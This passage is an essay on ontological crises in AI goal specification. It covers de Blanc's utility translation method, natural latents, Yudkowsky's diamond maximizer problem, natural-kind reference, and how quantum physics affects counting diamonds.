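De Blanc observes that an agent can nearly recover its initial information after mapping a state to the other ontology and back. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but the method blurs the interior. In his figures for the round trip from the new ontology, the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, which is less than its probability of ending up in either neighbour (0.360 for square 2 and 0.355 for square 4).

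### Three goals under the same map

De Blanc tried one goal. The other two goals in this table use his φ.

| Goal | Utilities of the four old squares | Translated utilities of the five new squares |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Stand in the third square | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0) |
| Be as far right as possible | (0, 1, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3) |

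The goal of standing at the right end survives, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition. But this is mostly because the sensor can detect the right end. If φ sent new square 4 to the old right end, the old model would predict a reading of "right end" where the sensor reports neither end, and the penalty would be infinite. In both models, the agent is at the right end exactly when the sensor reports "right end", so the designer could have defined the goal over readings from the start, without a translation. The success is therefore little evidence of how the method handles goals that the sensor cannot check.

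"Stand in the third square" is such a goal. After the translation, the agent heads for the fourth square and values the actual third square at about half as much. Whether this is a mistake depends on which square the designer meant. In the old corridor, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. Those are now different squares, and the old utility function does not determine which one the designer meant. The people who wanted tails and a lion faced the same ambiguity when they learned of the Stonehenge coin. The corridor is symmetrical, and de Blanc's criterion gives a map and its mirror image the same score, so the criterion cannot favour counting from the left.

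De Blanc's own goal has the same ambiguity. A designer might have chosen the fourth square because a charging point is three steps from the left end. In that case, the agent should stop one square short of the new right end, but the translated utility sends it elsewhere.

With the third goal, the squares keep their order but not their spacing. Each step into or out of an end square is worth 1, while the two steps in the middle are worth about half as much. The spacing affects which risks the agent takes. If it could have the fourth square for certain or an even chance of the middle square and the right end, it would take the gamble, which is worth about 2.25, compared with 2 for the fourth square. If the designer had spaced the five utilities evenly from 0 to 3, the agent would have been indifferent.

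### Expansion, refinement or reconceptualization

De Blanc does not say what kind of awareness change the agent undergoes, so the verdicts here are inferences from his example. If we treat "location" as a variable that had four possible values and now has five, the discovery looks like Karni and Vierø's third consequence, and the change is an expansion. But the discovery doesn't determine which square is new. If you count from the left, the new square is the fifth, and the goal of standing at the right end assigns a utility of 1 to square 4 and none to the actual right end. If you match both ends first, the new square is the middle one, and the right end keeps its utility. Calling the change an expansion therefore doesn't settle what happens to the goal unless we also specify which square was added.

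Another option is to group the squares by sensor reading. The three readings remain, and each new square gives exactly one of them. If the readings are the old states, the five squares refine them by splitting "neither end" into three. That description is enough for the goal of standing at the right end, which can be stated in readings. It is too coarse for the goal about the third square, because the old ontology already divided the interior into two squares that give the same reading. The three new interior squares do not refine those two, because the boundaries have moved and no way of merging the three gives back the old pair.

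If we take the four squares as the old states and φ as the rule of correspondence, the new middle square corresponds to two old squares. By the four-part test, this makes the change a small-scale reconceptualization, even though the agent still thinks in terms of squares, ends, left and right. The change is also partly a refinement, because new square 2 and half of the middle square both correspond to old square 2.

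The figures 0.503 and 0.496 measure how much the middle square of the five-square corridor behaves like each of two old squares. They are not credences. The old squares no longer exist, so an agent in the middle square is not wondering which of them it is in. For the goal about the third square, the two old squares had utilities of 0 and 1, and φ resolves this conflict by averaging the utilities.

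This last description is the best of the three for judging goals about particular squares, because it uses the same states the designer used to specify those goals. But it has a serious weakness as evidence, since it could never have classified the change as an expansion, whatever the agent had discovered.

### Why the method cannot represent something wholly new

Each column of φ is a probability distribution over old states, so its entries must add up to 1. φ therefore maps every new state to one or more old states, even if the new state resembles nothing in the old ontology.

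Each translated utility is an average of old utilities, so it cannot be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. Suppose the agent discovers a pit in the corridor that no action leads out of, and where the sensor reads "neither end". The method has to describe the pit as some mixture of the four squares, so the pit can never count as worse in itself than the worst square. Likewise, nothing the agent discovers can count as better than the best state its designer had thought of.

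A state that gives an unfamiliar reading causes a different failure. If the sensor has a fourth reading that the old model never predicted, A₀φ gives it zero probability for every map φ, so every map gets an infinite score. The agent could treat an infinite score as a sign that it has found something new, but de Blanc's procedure only picks the map with the lowest score.

The designer could add a catch-all row to φ for "none of the old states", but would then have to specify that state's utility and how it responds to each action. De Blanc mentions a related problem in his list of open questions, in which only some states in a single model have utilities and the agent has to generalize to the rest. An expansion leaves an agent in that position, and composing U with φ does not help it.

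His plan for using the method in practice also avoids expansions. He expects an agent to have a probability distribution over many ontologies, perhaps all from one family that the programmer specifies. The programmer would define a utility function on one of them and have it translated to all the others before turning the agent on. An agent built this way would already give some credence to a five-square corridor, so finding out about the fifth square would be ordinary learning.

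### Objections to the method

De Blanc says that his method applies only to a certain class of ontologies and that the computation is intractable for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous models and models with time steps of different lengths. Because the search has local optima, different runs may settle on different maps, which may give the agent different goals. A low score also doesn't show that the translated goal is the one the designer had in mind.

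Soon after the paper appeared, readers raised two objections in a LessWrong discussion thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One reader agreed that the problem was important but thought that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology involved so many hard philosophical questions. The ambiguity of "third square" supports this reader, because the missing information is about what the designer wanted, and a better search would not supply it.

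The other reader liked the idea of matching models by bisimulation but asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical (D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ). De Blanc fixes the direction by always treating the model's own matrix as the true distribution, and he translates both ways between the models. But he does not defend his choice of divergence, and it affects the agent's goal. If the penalty were simply the probability missing from the true outcome, the middle square's penalties for moving right and left would add up to (1 − 0.715s) + (1 − 0.715(1 − s)) = 1.285, whatever s is. In the terms for translating in the other direction, s cancels in the same way. With the rest of the maps held fixed, every division of the middle square would score equally well, and the goal about the third square could give the middle square any utility from 0 to 1. The figure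 of 0.496 therefore depends as much on the choice of divergence as on the corridor.

Later work on AI alignment has treated the problem as unsolved. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, credits de Blanc with a preliminary examination and warns that the correspondence between two ontologies may be convoluted and full of edge cases. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, says that nobody yet has even a candidate formula for carrying a utility function over to a new ontology. Taken literally, that is too harsh, since U∘φ is such a formula, but it is fair if a candidate has to work for more than small, hand-written models.

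### When a variable is sure to carry over

De Blanc's method always produces a translation, however bad the fit. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a good translation is guaranteed to exist. They start from the fact that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have radically different internal structures, so their hidden states need not resemble each other even when both describe the same reality. This problem also threatens de Blanc's third requirement.

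Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to a pair of observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observables with a latent, which is a variable in an agent's model that the agent does not observe, such as its location in the corridor. Both latents must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once you know the latent, learning X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

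She can be certain exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning you can work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is roughly a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

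Because Bob's latent satisfies mediation, any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through it. Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so Bob's latent must determine it too. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob may use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. He may equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂, and these two conditions together give redundancy.

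The result means that the backward map takes each value of Bob's latent to exactly one value of Alice's. If Alice has the old ontology and Bob has the new one, the change can refine her latent but cannot reconceptualize it. Expansion doesn't arise, because the two agents already agree on the probability of everything they might observe. Wentworth and Lorell fix the observables in advance, as de Blanc does.

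The guarantee weakens gradually when mediation and redundancy hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the majority side in each. Either batch is nearly always enough to predict the majority side in the other, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

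Wentworth and Lorell define redundancy strictly, so that each observable determines the latent at least approximately. A looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent is easier to look for in data. A LessWrong post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, claimed to prove that wherever the looser kind exists, the strict kind exists too, to a comparable approximation. One step in that proof was invalid, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. If the new proof is correct, the strict definition loses little generality.

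The theorem does not apply to the corridor as a whole, because the two models predict different observations. If the agent starts at the left end and moves right three times, the old model predicts the reading "right end" and the new one predicts "neither". A reply in the forum discussion of *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the theorem has no version for agents who agree only approximately on their observations. But the theorem can apply to a part of the world where the predictions match. If the agent takes two readings in the same square, and each result has the same probability under both models, then either reading reveals whether the agent is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Once you know that, the other reading adds nothing. Any model that explains how the two readings are related must therefore contain the right end in some form.

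Neither reading shows which interior square the agent is in, so the third square has no such guarantee. A reader in the same discussion sees this as the main remaining challenge, since people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining.

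## What happens to the goal of making diamonds when atoms turn out to have parts?

Ordinary sensors cannot establish that a diamond is present, since a camera may send the same signal whether it faces a diamond or a good photograph of one. A designer who wants real diamonds has to state the goal in terms of the material, which requires a theory of what that material is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, posed the problem in 2015 in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*. The task is to describe a program that, run on a computer far larger than anyone could build, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. He chose diamond because it seems to have a precise physical definition, whereas a goal about human welfare would first need an account of welfare. If nobody can write the program even for diamond, the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason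 it is hard to give a machine a goal. One reader commented that diamond might not be much easier than what people care about.

Yudkowsky measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded (sharing electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any atom with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time its carbon atoms spend bonded this way. To set other difficulties aside, he considers an agent that runs on a computer outside the world it acts on and never meets another agent able to predict it. He thinks the main remaining difficulty is ontology identification, the problem of connecting a utility function to a world-model whose form nobody knows in advance.

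This definition already mentions protons, so discovering them cannot cause a crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares both produce one by imagining programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei.

### From atoms to protons

On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes the old ontology as a world-model made of tokens, one for each atom. A carbon atom's token has the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the tokens numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other tokens numbered 6.

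The smallest arrangement that scores anything has one carbon atom in the middle and four around it. The gas neopentane has this structure, with hydrogen atoms as the outer carbon atoms' remaining neighbours. Only the middle atom has four carbon neighbours, so a molecule of neopentane scores 1. Neopentane isn't diamond, but counting it hardly affects what a maximizer would make, because neopentane uses five carbon atoms for each one that counts, while in a large diamond nearly every atom counts.

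Now the agent learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. A backward map can turn any arrangement of these particles into an arrangement of tokens. It groups the protons and neutrons into nuclei and gives each nucleus a token labeled with its number of protons, ignoring the number of neutrons. It lists two atoms as bonded if they share electrons.

Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. About 99 percent of natural carbon is carbon-12, with six neutrons, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13, with seven. If each of the five carbon atoms in neopentane can be either isotope, the single old state becomes 2⁵ = 32 new ones, counting the five positions separately. All 32 map back to the same arrangement of tokens, so each has a translated utility of 1.

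By the four-part test, this change is a refinement, though neither Yudkowsky nor Soares describes it in these terms. The closest classification is in Pärnpuu's (2016) thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, which treats ontology identification as an umbrella term for many problems of unequal difficulty. One broad group of these problems concerns granularity, or the level of detail in a model, and the step from atoms to nuclei seems to belong to that group.

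As with the filmgoer, a refinement can change what the agent should do without changing its utilities. Half of any quantity of carbon-14, the isotope with eight neutrons, decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. An atom inside a crystal counts only while it and its four neighbours are all carbon, so in a diamond made of carbon-14, only (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, of the interior atoms would still count after that time. So the agent should build with the stable isotopes, even though a carbon-14 atom counts as much as any other until it decays.

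### Carbon by chemistry or carbon by weight

The map works smoothly because it identifies carbon by its number of protons. Chemists had good reason to choose this number, since it determines which bonds an atom can form. But before they knew about isotopes, they also distinguished elements by atomic weight. On a scale where hydrogen weighs about 1, carbon weighs about 12 and nitrogen about 14. Suppose the old ontology had identified carbon by weight instead.

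| New state | Old state by chemical behaviour | Old state by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-12 | Carbon | Carbon |
| Carbon-13 | Carbon | None |
| Carbon-14 | Carbon | Nitrogen |

If atoms are matched to the old elements by weight, carbon-13 is an expansion, because no element was thought to weigh 13. Carbon-14 would match nitrogen and would not count toward the goal. If a match on either feature is enough, carbon-14 matches both carbon and nitrogen, so the change is a reconceptualization. The old goal could have referred to either feature, much as Mahtani's coin example could be about tails or about a lion.

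Yudkowsky uses carbon-14 to make a similar point about values. A diamond maximizer that discovers neutrons learns that carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but weighs more, and must decide whether such atoms count. He compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of the parts people have. Redefining a category by its components may settle how to value borderline cases that nobody had considered. But he suggests that a formal part of the problem, such as how to redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, might be separable from these judgements.

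I expect most people would accept the chemical rule without hesitation, because a diamond's bonds make it hard and clear. "Refinement" is therefore a reasonable label for the isotopes. But the label still rests on a judgement about why someone wanted diamonds, and the old utility function does not contain that judgement.

### Why the agent may not find the map

A person who knows both theories can write down the backward map in a few lines, but an agent that has learned nuclear physics for itself may not have it. In Soares (2015), *The Value Learning Problem*, programmers train a system on outcomes labelled by how much diamond they contain. To make the labels usable, they inspect the system's first world-model and hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in it. When the system adopts a nuclear model, the tool may find no carbon.

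Every outcome in the new model then gets the same utility, so the system's choices depend only on what would happen if nuclear physics were false. Suppose it gives nuclear physics a credence of 0.999 and the old atomic physics 0.001. If the old physics were true, plan A would produce 10 units of diamond and plan B would produce 11. Since the nuclear model adds nothing to either plan's score, their expected utilities are 0.010 and 0.011, and the system chooses B. It would do so even if A would fill the real world with diamonds and B would make none.

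Yudkowsky also considers a stricter case, an agent whose hypotheses include only universes of indivisible atoms. He calls it AIXI-atomic, after AIXI, Hutter's universal agent. Experiments in nuclear physics cannot refute all of its hypotheses. The simplest one left is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the supposed universe outside the computer, and Yudkowsky admits that it isn't obvious how it would behave.

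He also observes that an agent that gives zero probability to universes made of quarks (the parts of protons) acts exactly like one that believes in them but assigns them all the same utility. We could not tell from the agent's behavior whether its beliefs or its goal were at fault. In effect, both agents care only about carbon that has no parts.

These agents treat indivisibility as part of what an old carbon atom was, so the backward map takes no new state to a diamond, and the discovery becomes a retraction. The physics is the same as in the refinement, but the rule for matching new states to old ones is different. Few people would choose the stricter rule on purpose, since chemists used the word "carbon" for a substance they could weigh and burn, whatever they believed about its smallest pieces.

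Changing the rule does not help if nobody can read the model. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensory input. People can understand the predictions because they correspond to signals from a camera. The program may also contain a detailed model of every atom in the room, but there is no general method for finding it. According to Soares's paper on world-models, anyone scoring such an agent by the diamond it makes would first have to identify how the program represents atoms.

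This difficulty can arise without any new physics. Yudkowsky expects a practical agent to model the world at several levels, using wing shapes to design an aircraft and atoms to do chemistry. Such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they consist of. If it only re-encodes its model, there is no awareness change under the four-part test, but the programmers' tool would still fail. We can tell from the kind of change whether a good translation exists, but with a learned model much of the difficulty is in finding it.

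### Pointing at carbon instead of naming a token

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways for the program to identify diamonds again after its model of the world changes. One is to search each new model for a structure that fits the same description. Yudkowsky's example describes a carbon atom in a diamond as a thing made of six smaller things of one type, six of a second and six of a third, that shares things of the first type with four similar neighbours arranged in a tetrahedron.

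Read literally, the description fits only carbon-12, which has six electrons, six protons and six neutrons. A carbon-13 atom would not count, and neither would its four neighbours, since each would have only three qualifying neighbours. In a diamond with the natural mix of isotopes, about 5 percent of the atoms would not count. Yudkowsky offers the description only as an example, but it shows how easily a search for the right object can decide by accident which isotopes count.

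Soares suggests that the system keep its labelled training data and reinterpret it as its world-model improves. The system might be able to use the same methods to infer both what causes its sensory input and what the programmers had labelled. He considers this promising but far from a usable procedure. Yudkowsky adds that when several matches fit, the agent should ask its programmers which one they meant, whereas de Blanc's method averages over the candidates. But if the agent also defined programmers in terms of carbon atoms, it might lose track of whom to ask.

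A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example. The goal is so simple that it tempts people to specify a model of the world by hand and say what diamond is within it, which nobody expects to work for realistic goals. An agent that learned the meaning of "programmer" from experience could presumably use the same learning process to work out what a programmer is under a new theory of physics. The commenter does accept that making agents care about things in the world is a real problem.

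I think this objection succeeds against the hard-coded token but does not answer the question of correspondence. A learned concept would probably survive the discovery of protons, as the concept of carbon did among chemists. But a system whose examples were all ordinary diamonds has to extend the concept to cases they did not cover, and there it must again choose between defining carbon by chemistry and defining it by weight.

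### Lonsdaleite and other forms of carbon

Lonsdaleite, a form of carbon that mineralogists have reported finding in meteorites, is such a case. Each of its atoms bonds with four others, as in diamond, so it is diamond by Yudkowsky's definition. But its layers of atoms stack differently, which makes the crystal hexagonal instead of cubic.

The old ontology already distinguishes diamond from lonsdaleite, so this difficulty doesn't come from nuclear physics. The old tokens record which atoms are bonded to which, and each atom has 24 others exactly three bonds away in diamond but 25 in lonsdaleite. The utility function gave both crystals the same number per atom. If the programmers wanted only the cubic crystal, they made a mistake in the utility function before the agent learned anything.

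The classification changes if the old ontology is coarser. If the old states record only how many carbon neighbours each atom has, distinguishing diamond from lonsdaleite refines one of those states. For a jeweller whose list of carbon materials contains diamond, graphite and charcoal, lonsdaleite is a new entry, so the change is an expansion.

BC8, a predicted form of carbon, may be another candidate, since its atoms also have four neighbours each. Silicon is already known to take this form at high pressure, and theory suggests that the carbon version would remain stable under ordinary conditions (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory [LLNL], 2024). An agent that only counts bonds would make diamond, lonsdaleite or BC8, whichever was easiest to make. Yudkowsky allows any crisp definition of diamond, provided that we are confident it has no maximum at something we would not recognize as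 diamond. Whether lonsdaleite violates that condition depends on whether the person judging it would recognize it as diamond.

### Matter with no place in the old chemistry

Nuclear physics also brings expansions. A neutron star consists mostly of neutrons packed together. An ontology whose states are arrangements of atoms has no state for it, and no rule about carbon and nitrogen can supply one.

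The gap is easy to fill for this goal because the utility function is a count of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. A neutron star has none, so it contains no diamond and scores zero. Soares's system has only labelled examples instead of a stated definition, and might extend them to a neutron star in many different ways.

Antimatter is a harder case. An antiproton has the same mass as a proton and the opposite charge, and physicists expect an atom with six antiprotons, and positrons in place of electrons, to form the same bonds as carbon. Nobody has made anything close to a crystal of such atoms. It would contain no protons, so a literal count would give it zero. Judged by chemical behaviour, it would count as diamond, although it would annihilate on contact with ordinary matter. The wording of the goal gives a number in this case too, but that number is less clearly the intended one.

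### Diamonds inside a computer

A computer that accurately simulates carbon atoms, each with four carbon neighbours, contains no new kind of matter. Physically, the old state is a computer with little or no diamond in it, but by structure the simulation contains exactly what the utility function was written to count, namely 6-tokens whose lists contain four 6-tokens. By that structural standard, the agent owns some diamond as soon as it imagines one, because its world-model uses the same tokens.

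Most people would say that the designer wanted the material and that a simulation does not count, but this answer is harder to write down than it looks. AIXI-atomic believes that everything its camera shows happens inside a giant computer, so it treats the diamonds in a jeweller's window as simulated and ignores them. If we tell the agent to value carbon only at the lowest level of reality, it may ignore every diamond we could ever show it, but if we tell it to value the structure wherever it occurs, it may fill computers with simulated carbon.

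Under a strict rule, the simulation corresponds only to "computer" and has a utility of about zero. Under a looser rule, it also corresponds to "diamond", and the case becomes a reconceptualization with two candidate utilities. A designer could try to avoid this ambiguity by specifying the level at which the jeweller's diamonds exist, whatever that level turns out to be. Many philosophers think words like "diamond" also get their meaning by pointing at examples.

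### Whether earlier usage settles a new case

According to a view associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, words such as "water" refer to natural kinds, groupings that exist whether or not anyone has a theory about them. Speakers attach the word to samples, and it then applies to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature, which scientists discover later. On this view, "carbon" always meant atoms of a certain sort, and people who knew nothing of protons were already talking about atoms with six of them. The backward map would then be a matter of fact for the agent to discover.

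LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, disputes the last step. He accepts that samples help fix what a word refers to, but argues that research often turns up several kinds that fit the samples about equally well. Scientists then make the word more precise in light of facts its coiners could not have foreseen. Their conclusion about what belongs to the kind is partly a stipulation, and the word's meaning has changed.

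LaPorte's best-known case is jade. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in composition and structure. A review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* contrasts this case with "fish". Experts persuaded the public that whales had never been fish, but they let people go on calling both minerals jade and decided that jade was two natural kinds. The reviewer concludes from these examples that no consistent policy governs such decisions.

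If LaPorte is right, the way people used the word "diamond" before lonsdaleite was discovered may not have settled whether lonsdaleite was diamond. Some people do call it "hexagonal diamond", and they might have called it just "diamond". The agent's trouble with the word would then come from the lack of a settled answer, not from a defect in its search.

Defenders of the older view can reply that a sample settles more than LaPorte allows, once the speaker indicates what sort of kind is meant. They can draw on LaPorte's own answer to the objection that pointing to a fossil of *Tyrannosaurus rex* cannot fix the reference of the name, because the fossil is also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing. He answers that the name was introduced for the fossil's species, and only one of these kinds is a species. Someone could likewise point to a stone and give the name "diamond" to the mineral it belongs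 to. Mineralogists classify minerals by crystal structure as well as composition, so the name would exclude lonsdaleite whatever anyone later decided to call it.

The reply is strong for common isotopes. Natural diamonds contain both carbon-12 and carbon-13, so anyone who pointed to a diamond pointed to both. It is weaker for lonsdaleite, because the word "mineral" excludes it and the sample alone does not. If the speaker had pointed to the same stone but named the form of carbon in which every atom has four carbon neighbours, lonsdaleite would have counted as diamond. For a simulated diamond, the sample doesn't settle whether a diamond's nature lies in its matter or its structure.

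Even with a complete theory of reference, the agent would know only what the word "diamond" applies to, not what the programmer wanted diamonds for. A programmer who wanted hard cutting tools might welcome lonsdaleite, and one who wanted gemstones might not, even if both had pointed to the same stone and used the same word.

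## Does quantum physics refine a goal or replace its concepts?

Temperature, like diamond, seems to have a precise physical definition. De Blanc's agent, which tries to keep a region of space at a set temperature, calculates the temperature from the motion of atoms. This works in classical physics because the atoms' average kinetic energy (energy of motion) is always 3/2 kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Quantum theory defines temperature differently, by how likely a system at equilibrium is to occupy each of its energy levels. The classical formula is then an approximation that fails for very cold or very stiff materials.

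Diamond is one of these materials. Atoms in a solid keep moving even at absolute zero, and diamond is so stiff that at room temperature, about 300 kelvin, its atoms have the kinetic energy that classical physics would predict at 700 kelvin or more. An agent that still judged temperature by atomic motion would find the diamond far too hot. It would try to cool the diamond and never succeed, because the atoms would move too much even at absolute zero.

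Before quantum theory, "temperature" covered both the average motion of atoms and the direction in which heat flows. Judged by heat flow, a diamond at room temperature still matches the old theory's state of 300 kelvin, but its atoms move as much as the old theory predicted for a much hotter diamond. By the four-part test this is a reconceptualization, but it is easy to resolve because someone who wants a warm room cares about heat flow. De Blanc's worry that quantum theory has no clearly defined atoms matters more for the goal of making diamonds, which requires counting atoms.

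### What happens to a count of atoms

A classical state of a box of atoms specifies where each atom is and how fast it moves. A quantum state instead assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of the atoms. According to the Born rule, the probability of finding a particular arrangement when you measure is the square of its amplitude's size. If several arrangements have nonzero amplitudes, the state is a superposition of them.

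Atoms and electrons therefore lack exact positions. A nucleus in a crystal spreads over a region much smaller than the distance to its neighbours, so it is still clear which atoms are next to each other. But the electrons in a bond spread over both atoms, and the bond weakens gradually as the atoms move apart. The theory doesn't define a point at which an atom stops having four bonds. On Arbital, Yudkowsky leaves the precise definition of "bound" to the reader.

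The philosopher of physics David Wallace considers such blurred boundaries normal. In *Decoherence and Ontology* (2011), he discusses vibrations in crystals that behave like particles as long as they last long enough. No exact lifetime determines which vibrations count as particles, but he thinks they are still real, just as a mountain is real without a precise edge. A designer could choose almost any reasonable limit for what counts as a bond without changing much about what the agent builds.

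Particles of one type also have no individual identity. In the old ontology each atom had its own token, so two atoms that could each be in either of two places had four possible arrangements. Two of these had one atom in each place and differed only in which atom was where. In quantum theory, those two are the same arrangement if the atoms are carbon-12 in the same internal state, so only three remain.

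One new state then corresponds to two old ones, so this is also a reconceptualization, of the kind in which an old distinction disappears. This doesn't affect a diamond maximizer, because both old states contain the same amount of diamond. But a goal about particular atoms can lose its definite meaning, for example if a jeweller's agent has to return the very atoms a customer left and somebody has vaporized them together with other carbon.

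### A superposition of ten diamonds and none

Suppose a machine in a sealed box makes ten diamonds if a radioactive atom decays within an hour and none if it doesn't. If the chance of decay is 0.7, quantum theory describes the contents after an hour as

ψ = √0.7 |ten⟩ + √0.3 |none⟩

where |ten⟩ is a state with ten diamonds and |none⟩ a state without any. The old ontology had a state for every number of diamonds, but none of them is ψ.

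If ψ only meant that the box held either ten diamonds or none and we didn't know which, the old states would be enough, and the agent would only need credences over them. Wallace explains that interference generally rules out this reading. In a standard experiment, a half-silvered mirror puts a particle of light into a superposition of two paths, and a second half-silvered mirror brings the paths together. With suitable path lengths, the particle always leaves by the same exit. If it had taken just one path or the other, it would leave by each exit half the time, as it does when something blocks one of the paths.

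The same mathematics applies to diamonds. The states (|ten⟩ + |none⟩)/√2 and (|ten⟩ − |none⟩)/√2 each give an even chance of finding ten diamonds, but a machine that could recombine the components would, in principle, turn the first into ten diamonds for certain and the second into none. An agent with such a machine would need to tell the two states apart, which it could not do using its old ontology.

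Neither de Blanc nor Yudkowsky says what kind of awareness change this is, so we have to classify it using the test. A strict rule of correspondence would make it an expansion. Under the looser rule that suited the flashes of light, ψ matches both "ten diamonds" and "none", so the change is a reconceptualization and the candidate utilities are 10 and 0.

### How decoherence brings back the count

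Nobody can build the recombining machine in practice, because of a process called decoherence. Air molecules and light bounce off ten diamonds but pass through an empty space, so the surroundings soon carry a record of which is there. To make the two components interfere, someone would have to erase every trace of that record.

The process is extremely fast. *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* (Saunders, 2022) gives a rate for a dust particle exposed only to the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. At that rate, within one second the particle can no longer show interference between positions more than about a hundredth of a millimetre apart. The process would take far less time in a lit room full of air.

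Wallace explains that after decoherence, you can predict the average result of any later measurement by calculating the result for each component separately and taking a weighted sum. For the number of diamonds in the box, this gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Quantum theory can also express the count without giving any atom a definite position. Physicists represent a quantity by an operator, a rule that acts on states. Saunders represents a property by a projection operator, which keeps the part of a state that has the property and removes the rest. Let Pₙ be the projection operator for having n diamonds. A state has exactly ten diamonds if P₁₀ leaves it unchanged. The operator for the number of diamonds is N = Σ n Pₙ, and its expected value in the box is

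⟨ψ|N|ψ⟩ = 10 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 7

Ten diamonds can be in an enormous number of microscopic states, and P₁₀ covers them all. Each of these finer states maps to the old state "ten diamonds" and inherits its utility, as in any refinement. Superpositions of different counts remain, but after decoherence an agent can plan as if it were merely uncertain about the count. For diamonds of any visible size, "approximate refinement" therefore describes the change better than "reconceptualization".

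Wallace acknowledges that the approximation has limits. Decoherence makes interference negligible but never quite zero, and it doesn't tell you which patterns to look for. Somebody has to divide the world into a system and its surroundings, and many divisions yield histories that look nothing like the familiar world. Wallace compares this with zoology, where no algorithm applied to the molecules of a nature reserve would tell you to look for tigers, but once you think of tigers, you can predict a great deal. So an agent could have a perfect quantum model and still lack N, because only someone who already has the concept of diamond can define N.

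The agent could treat ψ as a 70 percent chance of ten diamonds or as seven diamonds' worth of stuff. Both readings give a utility of 7 if utility is the number of diamonds. They differ if utility is the square root of the number, so that each further diamond matters less. The chance of ten then has an expected utility of 0.7 × √10, or about 2.2, while seven diamonds have a utility of √7, or about 2.6. The agent should average the utilities rather than the counts, because anyone who opens the box finds either ten diamonds or none.

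### If both outcomes happen

In the account so far, only one outcome happens when somebody opens the box. On the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation, both outcomes happen. The world divides into a branch with ten diamonds and a branch with none, and observers in each see only their own. Wallace thinks quantum theory implies this if we take it literally. He holds that branches are real in the way tigers and temperatures are, as patterns in the underlying physics that good explanations rely on. Saunders makes a similar point about light. If a field contains two beams pointing in different directions, we say there are two beams, not one beam without a definite direction.

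On this view ψ contains both old states, and the agent has to decide how to combine them.

| Rule for combining branches | Score for the box |
|---|---|
| Weight each branch by its squared amplitude (the Born weight) | 7 |
| Give each branch the same weight | 5 |
| Add up the diamonds in all branches | 10 |

The second score depends on how finely we divide the branches. If later events split the empty branch into nine while the other stays whole, equal weighting gives 1 instead of 5. Wallace says there is no answer to how many branches there are, because branching is continuous and has no natural smallest unit. But the total weight of all branches that share some large-scale feature is well defined. In his example, the branches in which tomorrow is sunny can have a combined weight of 0.7.

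The third rule would have absurd results for a maximizer. By measuring 20 quantum events with two outcomes each, the agent could turn one branch with ten diamonds into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 branches with ten diamonds each. It would then count more than ten million diamonds without moving any carbon atoms. With Born weights, the total stays at ten. On Arbital, Yudkowsky also leaves the treatment of quantum "measure" to the reader, but the simple sum clearly fails his condition that a definition must have no unintended maximum.

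Saunders argues that one can count branches after all, if they are defined to have equal amplitude. He takes the method from Ludwig Boltzmann, who counted the possible states of a gas by dividing them into cells of equal size. In the box there would be seven branches with diamonds for every three without, so the average is again 7. He objects to the usual count because it gives the same ratio whether the squared amplitude of |ten⟩ is 0.7 or one in a million, and changes only when the amplitude reaches zero.

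Other writers deny that these considerations establish the Born weights. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) argues that probability can enter Everett's picture only if every branch has the same weight. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) points out that if probabilities depend on the number of branches, and that number is undefined, we can conclude only that the probabilities are undefined too. The second objection is logically sound, but it wouldn't help anyone who has to choose a utility function.

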